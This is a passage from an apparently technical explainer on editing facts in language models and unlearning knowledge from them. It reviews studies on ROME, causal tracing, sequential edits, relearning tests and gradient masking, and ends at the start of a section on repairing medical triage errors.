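The edit changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, as intended. It also moves the stored location of Pike Place Market, a Seattle landmark with a similar key, halfway to Paris, and shifts the Colosseum's towards Seattle. Without C in the formula, the edit would have left the Colosseum's location unchanged but moved Pike Place Market's all the way to Paris. Including C halves the total squared disturbance to these two subjects. It can't remove the disturbance, because the market's key is the sum of the other two keys, so changing the location of one of the three always changes at least one other.

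Real keys are much longer, with 14,336 numbers each in Llama 3 8B, so the keys for two unrelated subjects needn't overlap much. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it protects the keys that are common there.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements that the model initially considers unlikely. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits, as percentages:

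| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it on paraphrases | Keeps the old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, and limited fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the location they had identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

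### Testing location fact by fact

Tracing effects and editing success might both be highest in the middle layers on average, even if the layer where tracing peaks for a particular fact isn't a good place to edit that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, and MEMIT, a later method that spreads an edit over several layers, uses a similar region. But for many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

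Each fact was edited at layer 6 and, separately, at eight other layers spread through the network. The rewrite score measures how much an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

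They also fitted regressions to the scores from all the layers together. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to the layer alone.

### How much the ceiling matters

One concern about this result is that ROME almost never failed, which left little variation in edit success between facts for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

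The near-perfect scores also change what the 94.7% means. The errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all the scores, which is roughly what one would see if edits at layer 28 scored close to 0 and all the others close to 1. The 94.7% therefore seems to show little more than that edits at the last layer don't work. This is expected, because ROME writes the new value at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt. No attention layer comes after the last MLP layer.

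For one question, the ceiling is itself the answer. If an edit works nearly everywhere, its success at a traced layer can't show that the fact was stored in that layer. But the headline figures are weak evidence about whether tracing would help when edits are harder. For that, the other measures and methods in the paper are more informative. The table shows the share of variance explained:

| Edit and measure | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
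|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite score | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| ROME, similar subjects | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| MEMIT, rewrite score | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning five layers, rewrite score | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.777 |
| Fact Forcing by fine-tuning five layers, rewrite score | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The paraphrase score best addresses the worry, because the layer explains only 28% of its variance and leaves much for tracing to explain. Tracing adds only 2.4 percentage points. Even this gain may not support tracing, because the regression counts negative relationships as well as positive ones. On a combined score for rewriting, paraphrases and similar subjects, facts with larger tracing effects did slightly worse at most layers.

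Hase and colleagues also varied the goal of the edit. They tried restoring the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy, erasing the true answer, and making the true answer more probable. In another variant, Fact Forcing, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the weights until the model gave the true answer anyway. This has no practical use, but it is the variant closest to tracing because it has the same input and goal. It produced the strongest relationship they found, yet tracing still added only 3.2 points. Always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than following the tracing results.

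The results were the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers; for these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. This counts against another possible objection, that every layer holds a part of each fact. The results also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by setting states to zero instead of restoring them.

So near-ceiling success limits what the headline figures can show, but it does not undermine the main finding that tracing a particular fact does not help to choose the layer for editing it. This finding does not show that localisation is useless, because the regressions attribute anything that tracing gets right on average to the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of the subject's last token, and editing there works better on average. They tested short factual prompts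 in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. When Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, later layers were mostly better, the opposite of the trend for the other scores.

Some researchers now edit without tracing first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. That default comes from traces of facts about the world, but the edit can work even if moral judgements are stored elsewhere.

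### Why an edit works where the fact is not stored

The update formula can work whether or not the layer stores the fact. The term r is the new value minus the layer's previous output, so it cancels that output even if the output had nothing to do with Seattle. The edit needs only a key that singles out the subject and a value that later layers will act on, and many layers can meet both conditions. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up across five or ten others.

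Makelov and colleagues explain this more specifically by connecting edits to the misleading directions they found with activation patching. They proved that for every patch along a single direction in an MLP layer, some rank-one edit changes the layer's output at the patched token in exactly the same way.

Let u_A be the neuron activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" and u_B those at the end of "Colosseum". Patching along a direction v of length 1 adds c × v to u_A, where c = (u_B − u_A)·v. The layer's output therefore changes by c × Wv. Now leave the activations alone and change the weights to

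new W = W + a bᵀ, with a = c × Wv and b·u_A = 1

For the activations u_A, the output changes by a × (b·u_A), which again equals c × Wv. Many choices of b satisfy the condition. The ROME update uses b = C⁻¹u_A / (u_AᵀC⁻¹u_A), which changes the outputs for other keys least.

In the three-value network from the patching example, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and patching the mixed direction raised the output for the state (1, 0, 1) from 1 to 5. For this patch, a = 4. Choosing b = (1, 0, 0) gives the equivalent edit, which changes the weights to (4, 2, 1) and the output to 4 + 1 = 5. The edit connects the output to the first value, which previously had a weight of 0. This also changes the output for other inputs, so an input of 2 now gives 10 instead of 2.

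The same thing can happen in a language model. The proof shows how to turn each misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found for facts in GPT-2 XL into a weight edit that works in a layer that doesn't supply the fact. The edits could still have failed, because a weight change acts on every token while a patch acts on only one. But when Makelov and colleagues tested them, the results closely matched those of the patches.

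The proof shows that such edits exist, but not that ROME's edits to GPT-J worked this way. Makelov and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation of the findings of Hase and colleagues. Since an edit can succeed in a layer that had no part in recalling the fact, a successful edit is no better evidence of where the fact is stored than the trained edits at random attention heads were of where truthfulness is represented.

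### Paraphrases and neighbouring facts

Someone who wants to use an edited model needs to know what else the edit changed, but may not care where the fact was stored. They can learn very little about those other changes from seeing the model give the new answer to one prompt.

Scores on paraphrases depend heavily on what counts as a success. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would still have output something else. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, required the new answer to be the model's most probable output. They made 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen3-8B with a method designed to stay stable. On CounterFact, the success rate was 98.8% on the edited prompts but only 54.4% on paraphrases. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the success rate on paraphrases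 was 89.1%.

The 54.4% can't be compared directly with ROME's 96.4%, since the model, the method and the number of edits also differ. CounterFact is also a hard test, because its new answers are false and initially unlikely, and its paraphrases begin with unrelated text that the model has to ignore. Still, if an edit works for only about half of such rewordings, the model is far from having learned the fact.

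When testing whether an edit alters neighbouring facts, the choice of neighbours matters most. Meng and colleagues found that random unrelated facts were a poor test. On ZsRE, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly both before and after editing with ROME, and several cruder methods scored about the same. Under the update formula, side effects fall on keys similar to the edited one, so CounterFact tests subjects that share the old answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the test might include a question about the Louvre.

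Scores for neighbouring facts should also be compared with a baseline. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact facts was 20.8% after 10,000 edits. Two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged scored only 21.6%, so the edits caused almost none of the shortfall from 100%. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000, a loss of about a fifth.

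### Implied facts and free text

Using ROME to change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris does not also place it in France or remove it from a list of Seattle's landmarks, as it logically should. Meng and colleagues note that even reversing a statement requires a second edit, because the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which edits often failed to change facts that followed logically from the edited one.

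Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested this more broadly. They edited 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters using AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts changes to directions the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. Their test questions came from networks of related facts in economics, physics, history and biology, arranged from broad concepts down to specific cases. They asked for the edited fact directly and in reverse, combined it with other facts in several steps, and looked for traces of the old belief. They also tested knowledge that should have stayed the same.

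The edits often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact concerned a broad concept. Broad and central concepts were also the hardest to change fully. With more editing data, the new facts could start to contradict the rest of the model's knowledge. Editing improved accuracy within the edited subject but made the models less reliable on questions about other subjects and on deliberately misleading questions. Facts about history were harder to change than facts about some other subjects.

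Together with the earlier studies, this suggests that an edit can fail to change facts that should follow from it and still change facts that should stay the same. Both can happen because the side effects of a rank-one change depend on how similar the keys are, and facts with similar keys needn't depend logically on each other. However, most of the questions were multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option from four without being able to use the fact when it writes. A language model also generated the networks of facts behind the questions.

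Other failures appear when an edited model generates free text. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he "often collaborated with a fellow physician", and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit clearly affected text beyond the original prompt, and the model's account of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed in physics and astronomy. But the model made up the claim about the vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will add plausible details that have no basis, which would be a problem even if the inserted fact were true.

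Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning, using 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact as they were to judge the fine-tuned model's text more consistent. They also tended to find ROME's text less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency score had not detected.

When Luo, Zhou and colleagues asked edited models open-ended questions, they identified six kinds of failure. Editing damaged general performance more than a method designed to make models forget did. Open-ended questions are closer to how people use a language model than fixed sentences to complete, but they still fall short of realistic use. A realistic test would insert true corrections instead of invented falsehoods, let the model answer at length in ordinary conversations, and check whether the old fact returned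 later in the same answer. High scores on CounterFact are little evidence that an edited model would pass such a test.

### Many edits in sequence

Facts change, so keeping a model up to date would require successive edits. ROME's derivation covers only a single edit to the matrix that training produced. By the thousandth edit, the matrix has already been changed 999 times, and the formula for the new edit doesn't preserve those earlier changes.

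Liu and colleagues compared two ways of making 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. When they calculated all the changes jointly, the edits worked and the model kept its general abilities. When they applied MEMIT or AlphaEdit one edit at a time, the edits stopped working after about 2,000, and the model could no longer classify the sentiment of a sentence.

They trace the failure to growth in the weights, and a one-number version of the problem shows how it happens. Suppose every key equals 1, the protection for old knowledge also has strength 1, and each edit asks for the same change, r = 1. The table shows the total change to the weight:

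| Method | Change after t edits | After 3 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | t/2 | 1.50 | 5,000 |
| Protects earlier keys | 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1) | 1.08 | 8.8 |
| Matches the joint solution | t/(t + 1) | 0.75 | 0.9999 |

The first method adds half the requested change every time, however often it has done so before. The second makes smaller and smaller additions, but they still accumulate. The third subtracts what earlier edits have already achieved:

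new Δ = Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀ A⁻¹

Δ is the total change so far, and A combines the model's original keys with the keys of every edit, including the new one. Liu and colleagues proved that this rule gives the same weights as calculating all the edits jointly. They also proved that, in the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits under the first method, grow in proportion to its logarithm under the second, and stay below a fixed limit under the third. The worst-case results assume that the keys and the requested changes stay bounded.

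The new rule held up well in Qwen3-8B on CounterFact:

| Edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 70.5% |

The model stayed usable throughout, but about one edit in eleven no longer worked by the end. The paraphrase score was weak from the start, and keeping the model stable did not fix it. The weights were also still growing at the end. In layer 4, the first of the five edited layers, their size rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, though the growth slowed from 7 in the second thousand edits to 3 in the last thousand.

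The guarantee holds only if the editor calculates every key and every requested change from the original weights and treats each edited layer separately. MEMIT normally lets a change in one layer affect the calculation for the next, which the proof doesn't cover. Rounding errors also matter in practice. A fast version of the rule made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT. But in Liu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, the fast version's success rate after 10,000 edits was 81.2%, while a version that recalculated the total change from the original weights each time matched the joint solution's 91.3%.

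Liu and colleagues took the layers to edit from earlier work and changed only how the edits accumulate, so this stability does not come from better knowledge of where facts are stored.

As with steering, the alternative is to leave the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared a stable version of AlphaEdit, which edits the weights, with a method that puts worked examples of the new facts in the prompt. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, prompting succeeded on 100% of the edited statements and 51.2% of the paraphrases, while the weight edits succeeded on 92.5% and 71.4%. In GPT-J, an older model that makes less use of examples in its prompt, the weight edits did better on both measures, with 95.6% and 61.5% against 75.3% and 32.5% for prompting.

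## Removing knowledge from a network

Unlearning aims to delete knowledge from a network, such as a private person's phone number or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, whereas editing replaces one answer with another. Deletion is harder to demonstrate than a changed answer, because a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information.

Suppose a network names the sports of 16 athletes in two steps. Early layers look up each athlete's sport, and a later component carries it to the output. Switching off the later component makes the network fail on all 16 athletes, and so does erasing the 16 stored entries. The outputs alone don't reveal which was done, but retraining the network on eight of the athletes can. If the entries are still there, the easiest way to get those eight right is to switch the later component back on, which also brings back the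 other eight. If the entries are gone, the network has to learn the eight athletes' sports afresh, which gives it no information about the rest.

Three terms describe this kind of experiment:

- **Forget set:** the examples whose content the model should lose.
- **Retain set:** examples on which the model should perform as well as before.
- **Relearning test:** a short retraining of the unlearned model, followed by a check on whether forgotten knowledge that was not in the retraining data has come back.

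Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in their survey *SoK*, define unlearning as successful when the model's outputs are as close as possible to those of an ideal model, retrained from scratch without the forget set. This definition doesn't distinguish the two athlete networks, since both could match the ideal model on every question until someone retrains them. Ren and colleagues therefore also ask whether a method is meant to remove knowledge or just suppress it, and they review findings that many methods meant for removal may only suppress it. They suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require removal. But suppression protects little if outsiders can download the weights and retrain the model. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue for examining the weights as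 well as the behaviour.

### Changing random weights instead of located ones

Many unlearning methods locate the knowledge and change only the weights found there, which is meant to spare everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the location matters. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with 10% as the forget set and the rest as the retain set.

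Stronger unlearning usually damages more of what the model should keep, so which of two methods looks better can depend on the strength at which they are compared. Lee and colleagues mixed the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions, measured forgetting and retention for each mixture, and took the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. Their measure of forgetting depends on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model can complete the rest.

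The researchers first tried three published localisation methods. They used each method to pick 10% of the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, then trained only those vectors to remove the knowledge. Random choices of the same size did better, scoring 0.529 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 in OLMo 2 7B, against 0.508 to 0.542.

The methods might simply have found the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided the location themselves:

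1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set only. This gives a reference model that has never seen the forget set.
2. Choose 10% of the vectors at random and train the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors.

They did this with four unlearning methods in two models. Changing the true location gave a better trade-off than changing the other vectors in four of the eight comparisons and a worse one in the other four. The average gap was never more than 0.018, and no p-value was below 0.3. They then trained each set of vectors to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs directly, layer by layer, and the other vectors did about as well as those at the true location.

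Five runs per comparison can't rule out a small advantage for the true location, but they are good evidence against a large one. This result extends what Hase and colleagues found for editing, but here the researchers knew the location for certain.

However, the study measures only the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and reports no relearning test. Lee and colleagues changed other vectors and left the ones that had learned the facts exactly as they were, so the training must have counteracted the stored information without erasing it. That is enough for the trade-off, but one would then expect the knowledge to return.

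### Targeting the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did test whether removed knowledge returns. They used facts that Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B had learned in ordinary training, including the sports of 1,567 athletes. As in the athlete example above, they hypothesized that early MLP layers look up the sport and later components extract it. Tracing methods score a component by its effect on the output, so they should tend to select the extraction components, and training those would hide the fact without removing it.

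To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. They then fine-tuned only the selected components. In one experiment, the goal was to forget the sport of every basketball player:

| Weights trained | Still answers "basketball", original prompt | Still answers "basketball", multiple choice | Other athletes correct |
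|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Chosen by a fast approximation of patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% |

Most of the methods appear to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the models trained at traced locations could still use the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers worked best, though training the whole network also brought the multiple-choice score below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The random components are a poor comparison because training them failed even on the original prompt. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for three of the approaches but reused the causal tracing settings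 for the random components.

In the relearning test, the models first learned to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They were then retrained on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back with locations chosen by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% with the lookup layers.

This is good evidence that tracing identified a bad place to unlearn. It is weaker evidence that the lookup layers are special, because an appendix describes training random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers or the whole network as "competitive" with training the lookup layers on relearning. The result also rests on a single task. On CounterFact, no method recovered more than 7% accuracy, so the retraining was too weak to distinguish the methods. The basketball experiment couldn't be used for relearning because all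 of its athletes share one answer, which a model retrained on half of them can reasonably guess for the rest.

Guo and colleagues also applied probes to the unlearned models. The probes could still recover the true sport from early layers almost perfectly in models trained at traced locations, but much less often in models whose lookup layers were trained. This supports the hypothesis, but it is not independent evidence, because the researchers had chosen the lookup layers using the same kind of probe.

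The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether location matters. Lee and colleagues tested whether changing the true location does less damage to other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. They compared two random sets of vectors drawn from the whole model, so neither set belonged to a particular stage of the computation. Guo and colleagues compared an early stage with a later one and tested whether the knowledge stays hidden under new question formats and retraining. The stage could affect how robust unlearning is even if the exact neurons make no difference to the trade-off between forgetting and damage to other knowledge. The studies agree that existing methods for locating knowledge often do no better than ignoring location.

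### Personal data in known weights

To test whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold the knowledge, researchers need to know which weights those are. Finding them with another localisation method would show only whether the two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing which weights would hold the knowledge before training the model on the data.

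OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B were trained further on ordinary text mixed with 1,200 invented personal profiles, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The profiles were divided into six groups, each with its own random 5% of the weights eligible for assignment. Training on a profile could change only its group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set. For each type of data, the released test covers 200 profiles that the model had memorised, half to forget and half to retain.

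Boglioni and colleagues measured localisation by AUC (also called AUROC), which here shows how well a score separates the forget groups' weights from all the others. Each weight's score reflects how much unlearning changed it, or how far unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the data. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. They calculated several versions of the score and reported the most favourable one for each method.

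They tested three ordinary methods:

- **SimNPO** trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely, and can change any weight.
- **MemFlex** uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- **AlphaEdit** edits MLP layers that earlier work had singled out.

The fourth method, an oracle, received the true location and could change only those weights. It used a simple objective that raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. These are the results for email addresses:

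| Method | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | Forget-set tokens still correct, 1B | Forget-set tokens still correct, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The oracle's AUC is high by design and mainly shows that the measure works. The ordinary methods' AUCs are more informative. They were at or barely above chance, including for methods that made the model stop giving the addresses. MemFlex suppressed the addresses in the 7B model as thoroughly as the oracle did, but without favouring the right weights at all. SimNPO had the best AUC of the three, but it also destroyed much of the 7B model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

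For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues retrained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people. The models had memorised these people's data, but they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers then prompted the models 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten profiles and counted the profiles that leaked at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge, whereas imprecise unlearning obscures it.

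There are several exceptions:

- On phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the oracle did, although its AUC was only 0.512 to 0.516.
- MemFlex, which did badly on email addresses, leaked no phone numbers at all in the 7B model.
- The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model across all types of data. Boglioni and colleagues can't say whether larger models really forget better or whether their test was too weak for the 7B model.

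SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same profiles. The overlap was complete for driver's licence numbers, so some data may be hard to remove whichever weights change. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues attribute differences in difficulty partly to the circuits that encode the information, and propose a way to estimate the difficulty before unlearning.

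The SimNPO exception shows that precise localisation isn't necessary for resisting this particular test. Whether localisation helps is also less certain than the email results suggest, because the oracle differed from the other methods in its objective and settings as well as its location. Boglioni and colleagues tested relearning but didn't apply the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of weights for comparison. Lee and colleagues made that comparison but didn't test relearning. An experiment that did both would show whether knowing the location makes removal last.

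### What artificial placement can show

When researchers plant knowledge at a location they chose, they can check whether a localisation method finds it. If the method misses that location but still passes the usual tests, those tests don't measure localisation. LACUNA shows that this happens with the methods it covers. Planted knowledge can also show how much perfect localisation would help.

Confining knowledge to a small share of the weights during training can't show that ordinary training also localises it. Ordinary training can change every weight on every example, so a fact may spread across much of the network or share weights with many other facts. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage may not be very localised in ordinarily trained models, and Lee and colleagues give a similar warning about their own design. When memorisation was confined to 5% of the weights, the models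 memorised fewer profiles than they did without restrictions, and with 1% or 2% they didn't memorise enough to be usable. Without the restriction, training would presumably have used more of the network.

The choice of weights also shows only that training could write the profiles there. The network uses its other weights too when it retrieves the profiles, and intervening on some of those might work just as well.

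### Choosing weights by the predicted effect of changing them

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, argue that finding where a fact is stored and choosing which weights to change are separate problems. They wrote synthetic facts into either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Their localisation score identified the correct location with an AUROC of 0.981. They then tried unlearning 36 targets through each set of weights. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of them, and the weights that worked better were the ones storing the target in only 17 cases.

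The agreement in 17 of 36 cases follows almost automatically from the adapter's success, so it is weak evidence that location is irrelevant. If each set of weights held half of the facts, as the paired design suggests, a method that always preferred the adapter would agree with the storage location 18 times. The experiment shows that an easily trained set of weights can be the better place to intervene even when the fact is stored elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how to choose among similar weights in the same model.

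For that choice, Qian and colleagues propose a score based on what an unlearning step would do if it changed only one group of weights:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (size of predicted general disturbance + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The predictions come from gradients. If u is the direction of the unlearning step and g is the gradient of the loss on some test data, both restricted to one group of weights, a small step of size η changes that loss by about −η(g·u). The researchers calculate this change for the forget set, the retain set, other behaviour they want to protect, and neutral text. The predicted damage is the larger increase in loss on retained or protected behaviour, or zero if neither gets worse.

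They combined the score with a procedure that can revise the choice of weights partway through training. On questions about fictitious authors, the combined method beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. However, it led random choice by only 0.005 with one unlearning objective and 0.007 with another. It led WAGLE, a localisation method that Lee and colleagues had tested, by 0.136 and 0.298. Random choice therefore did far better than WAGLE, and it also beat six of the other eight methods under both objectives. This agrees well with Lee and colleagues' finding.

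On the 7B LACUNA model, the new method led in all six comparisons with two of the objectives. With a third objective, several older methods scored higher overall, and a rerun with new random seeds changed the order of the top two. Qian and colleagues measured forgetting and damage at the end of unlearning but did not retrain the models afterwards, so they did not test whether choosing weights this way makes removal last.

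### Confining knowledge during training

A developer who knows in advance what they may want to remove can avoid the search for a location. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, reserves part of the network for a chosen subject during training, so that deleting this part afterwards removes the subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

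- On text labelled as the target subject, the whole network runs, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- On text labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. For the relearning test, they measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as a normally trained model:

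| How the model lost biology, or never learned it | Biology text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

This experiment supports a stronger claim than the others because it includes a comparison with models never trained on the articles. The model with the deleted weights relearned biology as slowly as the most strictly filtered one, so by this test little usable biology was left. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text to relearn it, which suggests that most of its knowledge had only been hidden. The developer also chose the location, so the claim doesn't depend on inferring it from a finished network. The rest of the network was trained to work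 without that part, which LACUNA's training did not require.

Filtering the data could achieve the same result if the labels were perfect. Gradient masking has the advantage of tolerating labelling mistakes, because once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also tends to change them more than the rest of the network. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and then tried to remove Spanish. Masking removed more of it than filtering did, and the leakage into other weights fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

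The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%, and these models are tiny by current standards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea by moving hazardous knowledge in an existing model into removable experts, subnetworks that the model activates only for some tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to behaviour instead of knowledge, in models of up to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and 32 billion with fine-tuning.

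### When kept and unwanted knowledge overlap

Even a perfectly located piece of knowledge may be hard to remove if the network uses the same internal structure for knowledge it should keep. Researchers call this entanglement. Testing its effect requires models that differ in entanglement but have learned from the same data. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used selective gradient masking to produce such models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

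They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, applying the masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They did not delete the reserved weights. More masking made the models' final-layer states for biology articles more distinct from those for other articles, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. They then used three ordinary methods to unlearn biology in every model, without using any information about which weights were reserved.

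At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the least entangled ones under two of the methods, including RMU. Under the third method it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the results for different models overlapped within their margins of error. The models formed two clusters instead of showing steadily less damage as masking increased, and under RMU the 20% model did about as well as the least entangled ones.

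This is good evidence that the damage unlearning does depends partly on the trained model, and not only on the data or the unlearning method. Entanglement is the most likely cause, but Wybitul and colleagues point out that masking may have changed other properties of the models too. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which might itself make that knowledge easier to unlearn. They compared forgetting with damage but did not retrain the models afterwards, so it is unknown whether less entangled knowledge is also less likely to return.

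## Correcting errors without breaking correct answers

Unlearning succeeds when a model stops giving certain answers. Repair is harder, because the model has to replace wrong answers with right ones and keep the right answers it already gives. A test of repair has five parts:

1. Count the errors that the change corrects.
2. Count the correct answers that it breaks.
3. Do both on new cases, which played no part in finding the component or choosing the strength.
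4. Check whether the correction lasts, for example through further training, as relearning tests do for unlearning.
5. Compare the change with simpler fixes, such as a better prompt or a short round of ordinary fine-tuning.

The first two counts give the net effect. If a is the model's accuracy beforehand, c the share of errors corrected and b the share of correct answers broken, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ab

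Suppose a change corrects half of a model's errors and breaks 5% of its correct answers. Accuracy rises by 22.5 percentage points if the model was right half the time, but by only half a point if it was right 90% of the time, because there are then few errors to correct and many correct answers to break. At 90%, the correction rate has to be more than nine times the breakage rate for the change to raise accuracy.

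The formula counts every mistake equally. If a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, the two kinds of mistake need separate counts and weights.

### Correcting missed hazards in medical triage

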